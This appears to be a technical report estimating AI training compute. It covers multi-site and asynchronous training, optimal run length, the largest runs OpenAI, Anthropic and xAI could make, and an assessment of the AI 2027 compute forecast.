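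A lab can get around the limit on site size by linking sites with fiber-optic cable. Data parallelism is the natural method, because each site can hold a full copy of the model and needs to send only gradients. Epoch AI arranges the sites in a ring, where the data passing between two neighbors in each step is equal to the size of the model. The bandwidth needed is then roughly

$$\text{bandwidth} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{\text{time allowed}}$$

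In Epoch AI's 10 GW example, the model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for any token. All 72 trillion have to be sent, and at 16 bits each, sending them in 0.2 seconds takes about 6,000 terabits per second, or 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable across the Atlantic. A 2-trillion-parameter model, the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, would need about 160 terabits per second to do the same, somewhat less than MAREA's capacity.

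The distance between data centers matters less, because light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel through the 4,800 km of fiber connecting Epoch AI's 23 hypothetical sites. This delay and the transmission time together add at most 5% to the length of the run. Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

Training a model across several sites is harder than training it at one, though neither physics nor cost rules it out. Long links can fail, saving and restoring the model becomes more complicated, and laying cable through several states requires many permits. Epoch AI expects labs to prefer a single site as long as they can get enough power there, and to split runs across sites mainly above 10 GW.

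Power is the main reason to split a run across several sites, despite the added difficulty. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* identifies power as the constraint most likely to limit scaling first, ahead of chip manufacturing. A request to connect 200 MW or more to the US grid takes over 55 months to process, while several smaller sites could use spare capacity at existing power plants.

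### What Google and Microsoft have said

Google has the best-documented record of training across data centers. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* quotes Google's report that it trained Gemini Ultra on TPUs in multiple data centers. Google used model parallelism within each large block of TPUs and data parallelism between blocks, synchronizing the blocks at every step. It later trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings.

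Google did not say how many sites it used to train the first Gemini or how far apart they were, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. But several of Google's sites are close together. Its three sites in central Ohio (New Albany, Columbus and Lancaster) had about 437,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 28% of Google DeepMind's estimated stock. New Albany alone had 13%.

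Microsoft, which supplies many of OpenAI's chips, has mostly described plans, such as a network of AI data centers "to enable large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions". Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed* reports that Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, thought the sites would have to be relatively close together. Transformer reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said Microsoft had signed fiber contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers.

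The contracts suggest that Microsoft took the idea seriously, though fast links between data centers also have other uses. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI still considered multi-campus training uncommon in June 2026. OpenAI's description of Astra's pretraining mentions only the Texas site, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI trains frontier models across distant campuses.

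### Synchronizing less often

Sites need much less bandwidth if they don't synchronize after every step. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then average their total changes, apply the average to a shared model, and all continue from that model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that sites could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

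The efficiency loss grows with the number of copies. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 1.5. Eight equal sites would therefore do the work of about 5.3. If the penalty grows by the same factor with each doubling, two sites would do the work of about 1.75, so linking a second site would still be well worth it.

Douillard and colleagues developed a version of DiLoCo in which sites don't have to wait for one another. They divided the model into 24 fragments and exchanged one in the background at every step. A central program combines the fragments from whichever sites are ready, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that fails or falls behind can rejoin later.

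Google DeepMind (2026) says the system trained more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization in a test over ordinary long-distance links. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the test trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Sending 12 billion 16-bit numbers over those links takes 38 to 96 seconds, so conventional training would have spent most of its time waiting. Because the 20-fold gain is over a method badly suited to the network, it is weak evidence of the gain at sites with dedicated fiber.

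The results on model quality are encouraging but come from small runs. A 5-billion-parameter model trained in eight groups, with simulated failures at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for the same model trained conventionally without failures. That run took only about 3e22 FLOP, one twenty-thousandth of a low estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Douillard and colleagues found that the method compared better with conventional training as models grew, but they tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

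The method could also help labs train on chips normally used for serving when demand is low. In one experiment, Douillard and colleagues doubled the number of chips for part of a run to imitate a day-night cycle. Their system finished in 75% of the original time, the best possible result. Conventional training took 102%, because bringing in the extra chips and synchronizing over slow links canceled the gain.

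### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

Reinforcement learning can use distant chips without special methods for combining gradients. A remote site needs only a recent copy of the model to generate attempts, and it sends back mostly text. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit link, and a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take about 3 seconds to send back.

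Epoch AI explains that in asynchronous reinforcement learning, the attempts often come from a copy of the model that is two to five updates old, so remote sites can keep working while they wait for new weights. Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralized training, used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines generated attempts, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model.

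In reinforcement learning, updating the weights requires fast connections, but generating attempts can take most of the chip time, so one well-connected site could handle the updates while other sites generate most of the attempts. A run might then use, for example, 15% of a lab's chips in pretraining and 40% in reinforcement learning. Both utilization and the momentary share in the run-size identity should therefore be estimated separately for each stage.

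### Mixed fleets

Different types of chips may be hard to use together, even at the same site. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips, and expects its first AMD chips in 2027. Each type needs its own low-level software, and its fastest links usually connect only to chips of that type. Google, for example, joins TPUs into "slices" with a dedicated network that other chips can't use.

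Chips also sit idle when some groups run faster than others. Douillard and colleagues trained a small model on a mixture of two TPU types. The slowest group trailed the fastest by 18%, and they deliberately added some more variation. When every group had to wait for the others, the chips spent 84% of their time on useful work. When the groups could proceed independently, that rose to 100%, with no clear loss of quality on text benchmarks.

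This experiment shows that a lab can combine two generations of one company's chips. Combining Trainium with Nvidia chips would be harder, because the software and number formats differ more. Unless Anthropic has solved that problem, each of its pretraining runs can use only one company's chips.

Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that by September, New Carlisle would have about 820,000 H100-equivalents and Amazon's site in Madison, Mississippi, about 510,000, both mainly Trainium chips. Colossus 1 had 280,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips. A conventional run at one site could use at most 820,000 of the three sites' combined total of about 1.6 million, or 51%. Linking the two Trainium sites would raise the limit to 1.33 million. Adding Colossus 1 would also require mixing chip types.

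While a pretraining run occupies its Trainium chips, Anthropic could use its Nvidia chips and TPUs to serve customers, run experiments and generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Having several types of chip therefore limits a lab's largest run much more than it limits the total work the lab can do. The choice of chip for each new site also matters, because a gigawatt of one type can't easily enlarge a run on another.

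### The longest sensible run

With a fixed set of chips, a run that lasts twice as long performs twice as many operations. But a lab that starts later can use better chips and better training methods. Sevilla and colleagues calculated the best run length for a lab that wants to finish a model by a fixed date.

Suppose that compute and methods together improve at a continuous rate $g$ per year. A run of length $L$ years that ends on the fixed date must start $L$ years earlier, when each month of training is worth less by a factor of $e^{-gL}$. If the lab keeps the same chips and methods throughout, the value of the whole run is

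$$V(L) = L\,e^{-gL}$$

The derivative of this is

$$\frac{dV}{dL} = (1 - gL)\,e^{-gL}$$

The best length for a training run is $L = 1/g$, where $g$ is the continuous annual rate at which compute and methods together improve. Extending a run helps up to that length and hurts beyond it. If the combined improvement is fourfold a year, $g$ is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39, and the best length is 0.72 years, just under nine months.

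| Length of run | Value, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 4 months | 79% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.7 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 71% |

A lab loses little by training for six months or a year instead of the optimal nine months. Training for 18 months would be a clear mistake, because a rival that started nine months later would finish on the same day with a better model.

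### Which improvements count

The best length for a run depends heavily on what $g$ includes. Using their 2022 growth rates, Sevilla and colleagues found a best length of 3.6 years if only hardware improved, 1.2 years if training methods improved too, and 6.5 months if the lab's budget was also growing. Epoch AI later updated the rates to threefold a year for methods and 1.35-fold for hardware, or about fourfold combined. That gives a best length of 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

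The updated figure leaves out growing budgets because a lab can add new chips to a run already under way. If chips were all that mattered, the lab would then have no reason to wait for a larger budget. But it may have to keep the methods it chose at the start. In May 2026 Epoch AI added this case to Sevilla and colleagues' analysis. Let $g_H$, $g_S$ and $g_I$ be the growth rates of hardware, methods and spending, and let $G$ be the sum of $g_H$ and $g_I$. The best length then satisfies

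$$G\,(G + g_S)\,g_H\,L + g_S\,g_I\,(e^{GL} - 1) = G^2$$

With the 2022 rates, the solution is a run of 10.2 months. With the updated rates for hardware and methods, and spending that triples each year as OpenAI's has, it is about 6.6 months. Much of the compute in such a run comes from chips added late, so the lab loses relatively little by starting later with better methods.

The calculation also assumes that a lab owns its chips. A lab that rented a small fraction of the market's chips by the hour could wait until just before the deadline and rent a huge number for a short time. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, but largely under multi-year contracts for a substantial share of the world's supply, so their position is closer to ownership.

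Other considerations favor shorter runs. Sevilla and colleagues argue that uncertainty about future chips and methods makes it risky to commit to a long project. The nine months must also cover post-training, because the deadline applies to the finished model. Four months of pretraining followed by three months of post-training would already be close to the best total length.

### What happens when runs stop getting longer

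Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The estimate comes from 38 models, each among the five largest at its release. If the trend continues, runs will reach the 8.6-month optimum around May 2027, though the interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

OpenAI's runs seem shorter than this trend implies. A run in late 2026 would last more than seven months on the trend, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained for 90 to 165 days, and Infobae reports 90 to 120 days for GPT-6 Astra without giving a source. OpenAI might be able to lengthen its runs. If Astra trained for four months, training for eight months on the same chips would have doubled its compute, but the longer run would have used older methods, which would have offset some of the gain.

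Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, with longer runs contributing a factor of 1.4. Once runs stop getting longer, growth will slow to about 3.6-fold a year unless something else speeds up. After two years at that rate, the largest run would be about half the size that the old trend predicts.

Labs could make up the difference by adding chips faster, and Epoch AI considers this the main reason that training hardware might grow faster than its past trend. This would be difficult for a lab that keeps each run at one site, because the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year, already less than 3.6-fold, and Epoch AI expects no new record until the second half of 2027. Linking two equal sites would make up for about 20 months of lost growth in run length, even with the estimated loss from synchronizing less often.

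## Calculating the largest run a lab can make

The largest run a lab can make depends on how much other work it is willing to stop. OpenAI's 2025 figures allow the fullest calculation, because there are estimates of its chips at the start and end of the year and press reports of its audited accounts. A run that didn't disrupt OpenAI's service to customers or most of its experiments would use about 4e26 FLOP. Using every development chip for three months would raise that to about 2.4e27 FLOP, and using half of the serving chips as well would raise it to about 3.6e27 FLOP.

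### The ordinary case

OpenAI's stock grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.743 million during 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates. If a stock grows exponentially at a steady rate, its average over the year is the increase divided by the natural logarithm of the growth factor:

$$\frac{1{,}743{,}000 - 386{,}000}{\ln(1{,}743{,}000 / 386{,}000)} \approx 900{,}000$$

The table works from that average down to one run.

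| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average stock | As above | 900,000 H100-equivalents |
| A year at peak speed | 900,000 × 1e15 × 3.15e7 seconds | 2.8e28 FLOP |
| At 35% utilization | × 0.35 | 1e28 FLOP |
| Development | × 0.5 | 5e27 FLOP |
| Final runs of all released models | × 0.1 | 5e26 FLOP |
| The largest of those runs | × 0.8 | 4e26 FLOP |

The 35% utilization is near the low end of what large training runs achieve. OpenAI's chips as a whole probably did much less than 1e28 FLOP of useful arithmetic, because serving and experiments use chips less efficiently. That doesn't affect the last row as long as the shares measure chip time, because the final run's FLOP is then calculated from its own chip time and utilization.

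The one-half share for development comes from Epoch AI's rough split of compute for 2025. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft suggest a share of 62 to 73% instead, which would raise the largest run to between 4.9e26 and 5.8e26 FLOP. The one-tenth share for final runs is rounded from OpenAI's 9.6% in 2024. The four-fifths share for the largest run also comes from 2024, when GPT-4.5 accounted for about $400 million of the $480 million OpenAI spent on final runs.

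A run of 4e26 FLOP is about 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. It would use 4% of the year's total in the table. If it lasted 90 days, it would occupy about 147,000 H100-equivalents, or 16% of the average stock.

### All development chips on one run

To find a ceiling, suppose OpenAI stopped every experiment, all data generation and all other training at the end of 2025, and put the freed chips on one run for 90 days:

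$$1{,}743{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.35 \times 7.78 \times 10^{6} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is six times the ordinary case, partly because the ordinary case uses the average stock and this one uses the year-end stock, which is almost twice as large. The run would therefore take place in early 2026. If OpenAI had done it in the last quarter of 2025, when the stock averaged about 1.45 million, the result would have been 2.0e27.

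The result is also proportional to the run's length. In its study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI considered runs of two to nine months, which would give 1.6e27 to 7.2e27 FLOP here. But a lab that stopped all experiments for nine months would have little idea how to train its next model.

### Taking chips from customers too

If OpenAI also moved half of its serving chips to the run, the run would use 75% of the company's compute, or 1.31 million H100-equivalents. In 90 days, these chips would perform about 3.6e27 FLOP, which is 1.2e27 more than the development chips alone would perform.

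The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reports that OpenAI expected annualized revenue of $20 billion by the end of 2025, or $5 billion a quarter. If revenue fell in proportion to serving capacity, the cut would cost OpenAI $2.5 billion. Renting the same number of chips for 90 days at $2 an hour would cost about $1.9 billion, so OpenAI would do better to rent more chips if they were available. An estimate based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion would put the loss at only $1.6 billion, which is too low because revenue was growing along with the number of chips.

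The immediate loss could be much smaller than $2.5 billion, because most ChatGPT users pay nothing and OpenAI could cut their access first. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called its billion users "an investment" in an interview with Stratechery, and some of them would leave for rivals. OpenAI has made smaller cuts of this kind. In the same interview, Brockman said it canceled Sora, its video product, because it had to focus while "so compute bottlenecked".

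### What one site allows

All these calculations assume the chips can work together. The largest site linked to OpenAI at the end of 2025, Fairwater Atlanta, had about 370,000 H100-equivalents. If OpenAI had the whole site for 90 days, it could do about 1.0e27 FLOP there.

| OpenAI's run | Chips for 90 days | Without a site limit | At one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 147,000 | 4e26 | 4e26 |
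| Maximum development | 872,000 | 2.4e27 | 1.0e27 |
| Reduced serving | 1,307,000 | 3.6e27 | 1.0e27 |

The ordinary run fits at one site with capacity left over. The other two are too large for one site, so restricting them to one would make them the same size. OpenAI already has more development chips than the site can hold, so turning customers away would not allow a larger single-site run. It would help only if some of the chips at that site were serving customers and OpenAI could move that work elsewhere.

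OpenAI would have to link at least four sites to do the full 2.4e27 FLOP run. If the sites synchronized only occasionally, the run would be equivalent to about 1.8e27 FLOP of conventional training, based on the efficiency loss that Epoch AI reports for such methods.

An independent calculation gives a similar limit. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates how many such runs the largest site of December 2025 could complete each month. At 2e25 FLOP per run, 20 runs a month is 1.2e27 FLOP in three months. The largest site in Epoch AI's data at that time was Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, whose 470,000 H100-equivalents would do 1.3e27 FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilization. OpenAI's limit is lower because its largest site was smaller.

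Sites are also growing. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online for OpenAI's later models. If they were all Blackwell chips at one site, a 90-day run there could reach about 2.8e27 FLOP.

### What will happen and what could happen

The ordinary case is the right one for predicting what a lab will do, because it assumes the lab keeps running experiments and serving customers, and labs have strong reasons to do both. The maximum-development case is better for estimating the largest run a lab could make if it put that run ahead of all other development. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, that was about 1e27 FLOP at one site and up to 2.4e27 FLOP across several.

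The case in which a lab reduces serving applies to more extreme situations, such as a race in which the lab expects its next model to be worth far more than a quarter's revenue. This case matters mainly for labs that can already split a training run across sites.

The largest run a lab could make can be much larger than the one it chooses to make, as GPT-5 shows. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP to continue the hundredfold growth between earlier GPT generations. OpenAI released it in August 2025, so the training probably happened mostly in the spring. On 1 April, OpenAI would have had about 560,000 H100-equivalents if its stock grew smoothly. Half of those would have needed nearly four months to perform 1e27 FLOP, so OpenAI could just about have done it by stopping all its other development work. Instead, it trained a smaller model than GPT-4.5.

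### Anthropic in the first half of 2026

Anthropic doesn't disclose its chips, so the calculation has to start from dollars. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. At $2 per H100-equivalent-hour, that is about 3 billion chip-hours, and

$$\frac{\$5.93 \times 10^{9}}{\$2} \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \times 0.35 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}$$

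A price of $1.50 would give 5.0e27 FLOP, and a price of $2.50 would give 3.0e27 FLOP. Anthropic records the cost of compute as the capacity arrives, so the calculation does not need to average a growing stock of compute.

If Anthropic divides its compute as OpenAI does, with a tenth going to final training runs and four-fifths of that to the largest, its largest run would use about 3.0e26 FLOP. This is the weakest step in the calculation, because no one outside Anthropic knows its share for final runs and a large run can easily span two half-years.

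Anthropic spent about $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter. In the maximum-development case, 66% of that went to development, and the development chips could have performed 2.3e27 FLOP over the quarter. New Carlisle had about 670,000 H100-equivalents by the end of June and could perform 1.8e27 FLOP in 90 days at that size. The site limit therefore reduces Anthropic's largest possible run much less than it reduces OpenAI's.

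Moving chips from serving customers to training would cost Anthropic much more per FLOP than it would cost OpenAI. Moving half of Anthropic's serving chips for the quarter would add at most about 6e26 FLOP to training. Revenue was running at about $46 billion a year, so if it fell by half for the quarter, Anthropic would lose about $5.8 billion. That is nearly $10 billion per 1e27 FLOP, compared with about $2 billion for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Anthropic earns far more per serving chip, partly because it has fewer free users.

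All of Anthropic's figures are upper estimates in one respect, because the $5.93 billion includes chips that run Claude for Anthropic's own staff instead of training models. On the rough assumptions used earlier, internal use cost about $120 million in the first half of the year, or 2% of the $5.93 billion. Tom's Hardware deducted the most that free access could have cost, which may have made the figure too low by enough to cancel this error. By September, internal use may have cost about $470 million a month, so the same calculation for the second half of the year could give a figure that is clearly too high.

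### Checking the method against known runs

GPT-4.5 provides only a partial check on this calculation, because the one-tenth share for final runs depends mostly on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's cost. But the estimate of OpenAI's stock of compute is based on separate evidence, the company's power capacity.

OpenAI had an average of about 214,000 H100-equivalents in 2024, which provided 1.9 billion chip-hours. Assuming 71% of those went to development and 8% of that share went to GPT-4.5, the method gives 1.3e26 FLOP for the GPT-4.5 run. That is too low by a factor of 1.7, because Epoch AI's central estimates of 63,000 H100s and 122 days give 2.3e26 FLOP at the same utilization.

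The mismatch comes from the price per chip-hour. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's cost at about $2.12 per chip-hour, but OpenAI's estimated $7 billion of compute spending in 2024, divided by 1.9 billion chip-hours, is about $3.70. Either OpenAI paid more than the usual price, perhaps because it also bought storage and other services, or it had more chips than its power figures imply. If the power figures are right, GPT-4.5 took 14% of development chip time, not 8%. The mismatch seems to disappear in 2025, when the payments to Microsoft work out at about $2.20 per chip-hour.

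GPT-4.5's momentary share was about a third, since its training run used an estimated 63,000 of the roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents OpenAI had in the middle of 2024. That was nearly half of the chips OpenAI used for development. If the run used anywhere from 40,000 to 100,000 chips, its momentary share was between 20 and 50%.

For 2025, by contrast, the method overestimates the largest run. It gives 4e26 FLOP, but GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5's 2.3e26. Unless OpenAI's 2025 spending also paid for a larger model released later, the ordinary case is too high by a factor of at least 1.7.

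OpenAI's shares can be applied to xAI, a very different lab, using Grok 3 as an example. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to exceed an estimated 1e26 FLOP. The first 100,000 H100s at xAI's Colossus 1 came online in September 2024, and another 100,000 chips followed by February. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had about 34,000 H100-equivalents elsewhere at the end of 2024.

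If xAI had those other chips all year, it averaged about 80,000 chips in 2024, enough for 9e26 FLOP at 35% utilization. Even if xAI had no customers to serve, a tenth of that would be 9e25 FLOP, below the minimum for Grok 3. A 90-day run on the first 100,000 chips would have used 2.7e26 FLOP, or about 30% of the year's compute. So a young lab with one huge new cluster and few customers can put a far larger share of its compute into a single run than OpenAI does.

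For Grok 4, the method gives only an upper limit. xAI had about 200,000 Hopper chips at Colossus 1 from February 2025 and released Grok 4 in July. All of those chips running for 150 days at 35% utilization would perform 9e26 FLOP. If xAI spent half of that time on reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, the total would be about 6e26. Any pretraining before February would add to the total. xAI has not published a FLOP figure to compare with these estimates.

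### The missing figures for 2026

No public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model of 2026 seems to rest on more than guesses. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests 1.3e27 FLOP for the year's largest models, but this is an outsider's inference. When Stratechery asked about GPT-6 Astra's size and architecture, Brockman said OpenAI was not discussing such details.

Test scores can't establish how much compute a training run used. *Epoch AI's Models over 1e25 FLOP* looked for models that scored at least as well as the weaker models known to have used that much compute. This is a sensible way to find models worth investigating, but a high score may come from better methods rather than a larger run, as it did with GPT-5.

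Astra still allows a rough test, because its pretraining cluster was equivalent to at least 250,000 H100s. Infobae's shortest figure for the training was 90 days, while *GPT-6*, a commentator's page, puts pretraining at roughly January to July 2026. Neither source shows its evidence. At 35% utilization, 250,000 H100s would perform 7e26 FLOP in 90 days and 1.4e27 in six months.

If OpenAI's stock of chips kept growing smoothly and tripled in 2026, as its planned spending suggests, it averaged about 2.2 million H100-equivalents in the year before Astra's release in September. If half of that was for development, Astra's pretraining took between 6 and 11% of development chip time. The ordinary case's 8% for the largest run fits this estimate reasonably well, although post-training would add to Astra's total share.

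### How uncertain the result is

The table gives a plausible range for each factor in OpenAI's ordinary case. The stock range comes from Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the start and end of 2025. The other ranges are judgments based on the evidence so far. For example, the range for final runs goes from roughly GPT-5's share of projected 2025 spending to MiniMax's share.

| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
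|---|---|---|---|
| Average stock (H100-equivalents) | 645,000 | 1,130,000 | 1.75 |
| Development's share | 50% | 73% | 1.5 |
| Final runs' share of development | 4% | 23% | 5.75 |
| Largest run's share of final runs | 50% | 85% | 1.7 |
| Utilization | 25% | 50% | 2.0 |

Multiplying all the low values gives 5e25 FLOP, and multiplying all the high values gives 2.5e27, which is 50 times as much. But it would be a remarkable coincidence for every factor to be at the same extreme. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the combined ratio $R$ follows from the individual ratios $r_i$:

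$$\ln R = \sqrt{\sum_i (\ln r_i)^2}$$

This gives a ratio of about 8, or a range from 1.3e26 to 1.0e27 FLOP around a middle value of 3.6e26.

Uncertainty about the share of compute that goes to final runs widens the range far more than anything else. If that share were known exactly, the range would shrink to between 2.1e26 and 6.2e26. Knowing utilization exactly would barely narrow it, to between 1.4e26 and 9.5e26, and better counts of OpenAI's chips would help even less. An analyst with limited time should therefore look for evidence about experiments and final runs before refining the chip count.

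The errors may not be independent, because in a year with one enormous run, final runs take a larger share of development and the largest run takes a larger share of final runs. If the two shares always rose and fell together, the combined ratio would be about 12 instead of 8.

The maximum-development case is less uncertain because it doesn't use either of those shares. For a 90-day run on the year-end stock, with the same ranges for development's share and utilization, it gives 1.7e27 to 4.5e27 FLOP, a ratio of 2.6 between the high and low estimates. The largest run OpenAI could do in three months is therefore easier to estimate than the run it will do. If the run could last anywhere from two to nine months, the ratio rises to 6, and duration becomes the largest source of uncertainty.

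### Common mistakes

Most mistakes in these calculations come from combining numbers that refer to different times, units or amounts of work.

| Mistake | Example | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Using the year-end stock for the whole year | 1.74 million for OpenAI in 2025 instead of 900,000 | 1.9 times too high |
| Taking development's share twice | Halving a stock that already excludes serving | 2 times too low |
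| Using an annual share with the run's own length | Counting three months of a run that had 10% of the year's compute | 4 times too low |
| Applying a dollar share to FLOP | 9.6% instead of 17.5%, if final runs have twice the utilization of other work | 1.8 times too low |
| Treating all training as one run | OpenAI's $3 billion for training in 2024 instead of $400 million for GPT-4.5 | 7.5 times too high |
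| Using one price for all chips | $2 an hour for Anthropic's third quarter, if short-term chips cost $4 | 1.3 times too high |

Applying development's share twice is an especially easy mistake to make with OpenAI's figures, because two of them are about 900,000 H100-equivalents. The first is the average of OpenAI's whole stock during 2025, and the second is Epoch AI's estimate of the chips OpenAI used for development at the end of that year. Halving the first gives the average development stock. The second already excludes the serving chips, so halving it would remove them twice.

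The error from using a dollar share depends on what the analyst multiplies it by. In the ordinary case above, the total assumes that every chip runs at a training run's utilization, so the dollar share is used as an estimate of the share of chip time and is wrong only if prices differ. If the analyst instead starts from the FLOP that the lab's chips actually performed, which is a smaller total, using the dollar share underestimates the size of the final run.

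The price error has become more important in 2026, because short-term chips took about half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter. If every chip cost $2 an hour, that quarter's spending would pay for about 4.9 billion chip-hours. If the short-term chips cost $4 an hour and the rest cost $2, it would pay for 3.7 billion.

Mistakes in opposite directions can also cancel out. Someone who uses OpenAI's year-end stock for the whole of 2025 and then multiplies by development's share twice will get 4.8e26 FLOP for all final runs, almost the same as the correct calculation gives. So agreement between two estimates is weak evidence that either is correct, unless both list every factor.

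## Models that project the split and the largest run

Forecasting the size of a lab's largest run takes the same steps as calculating the size of a past one, but the forecaster has to project both the lab's stock of chips and the run's share of it. Published models have fairly similar estimates of how fast compute is growing, but their estimates of how much of it one run can use differ much more, and some don't account for the compute used by experiments.

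### AI 2027's compute forecast

Dean wrote his forecast in April 2025 as background for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. He starts with the world's AI chips, takes the leading lab's share of them, and then takes the share of the lab's chips that goes to training runs:

$$C = W \times \ell \times r \times P \times u \times T$$

Here $W$ is the world's stock of compute in H100-equivalents, $\ell$ is the leading lab's share of it, and $r$ is the share of that lab's compute used for training runs. Together they replace $N \times s$ in the run-size identity.

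Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Chip production would grow about 1.65-fold a year, limited by the supply of advanced packaging and high-speed memory, and the chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year. He also expected the leading lab's share of that stock to grow about 1.5-fold a year, so the lab's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

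The table shows how he divides the lab's compute in five of the seven periods he covers.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| External deployment (serving) | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
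| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average stock (H100-equivalents) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

Dean expects a lab with plenty of automated researchers to run short of compute for their experiments, so the projected compute for experiments grows fastest, from about 10,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to more than 5 million in late 2027. The projected share of compute for training runs halves, but the number of chips used for them still grows 30-fold.

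Dean then calculates the size of each training run in the scenario. These are the first three.

| Model in the scenario | Training period | World stock | Lab's share | Training share | Size of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 1e27 FLOP |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 4e27 FLOP |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 2e28 FLOP |

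For Agent-1, the three shares give

$$18{,}000{,}000 \times 0.09 \times 0.40 = 648{,}000\ \text{H100-equivalents}$$

At 30% utilization, the figure Dean uses for the lab's total compute, these chips would perform 4.1e27 FLOP in eight months. The same method gives 1.8e28 FLOP for Agent-2, which also matches Dean's figure, and 1.5e27 FLOP for Agent-0, which is somewhat more than his figure. In the scenario, the lab does no large pretraining runs after Agent-2. Instead, it trains that model further in two rounds during 2027, each adding about 1e28 FLOP.

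### How Dean's forecast has held up

Dean's estimates of total compute have held up well. He estimated an average of 1 million H100-equivalents for the leading lab in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimates imply about 900,000 for OpenAI. He projected a world stock of 18 million at the end of 2025, close to the roughly 20 million that manufacturers had sold by then, according to Epoch AI.

Dean's growth rate for the world's stock of compute now looks too low. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If it triples again in 2026, it will reach about 60 million, 50% more than the 40 million Dean projected. He also underestimated spending, projecting that the leading lab would spend $30 billion on compute in 2026, while OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion.

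The training runs he projected are much larger than those OpenAI seems to have done. He projected that Agent-0 would finish training in May 2025 at 1e27 FLOP, but GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, probably took less than a quarter of that. He projected that Agent-1 would reach 4e27 FLOP by February 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out seven months later, and its pretraining probably took about 7e26 to 1.4e27 FLOP, a sixth to a third of the projection.

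Almost all of this error comes from the training share. The lab Dean models performs about 1e28 FLOP during Agent-1's eight months of training, the same as OpenAI's total for all of 2025 in the ordinary case above. Dean assigns 40% of that compute to one run, compared with 4% in the ordinary case.

### Do different categories explain the gap?

For 2024, Dean's split between external deployment and development is close to later estimates. He puts external deployment at 33% and training and internal work at 65%, while Epoch AI estimates 29% and 71% for OpenAI. But within development, he assigns 40% of the lab's total compute to training runs and only 4% to experiments. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that final runs account for about 7% of total compute spending and all other development for 64%.

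Some of the gap arises because Dean's category covers all training runs, while Denain and Wu count only the final runs of released models. Dean says his 40% is consistent with a pretraining run on 100,000 H100s for four months, plus reinforcement learning on an average of 100,000 H100s for two and a half months. Together these use 650,000 of the lab's 3 million chip-months for the year, or 22%. Dean doesn't say what training made up the other 18 percentage points. That compute could have gone to failed runs, rehearsals and unreleased models, which Denain and Wu would count as other development.

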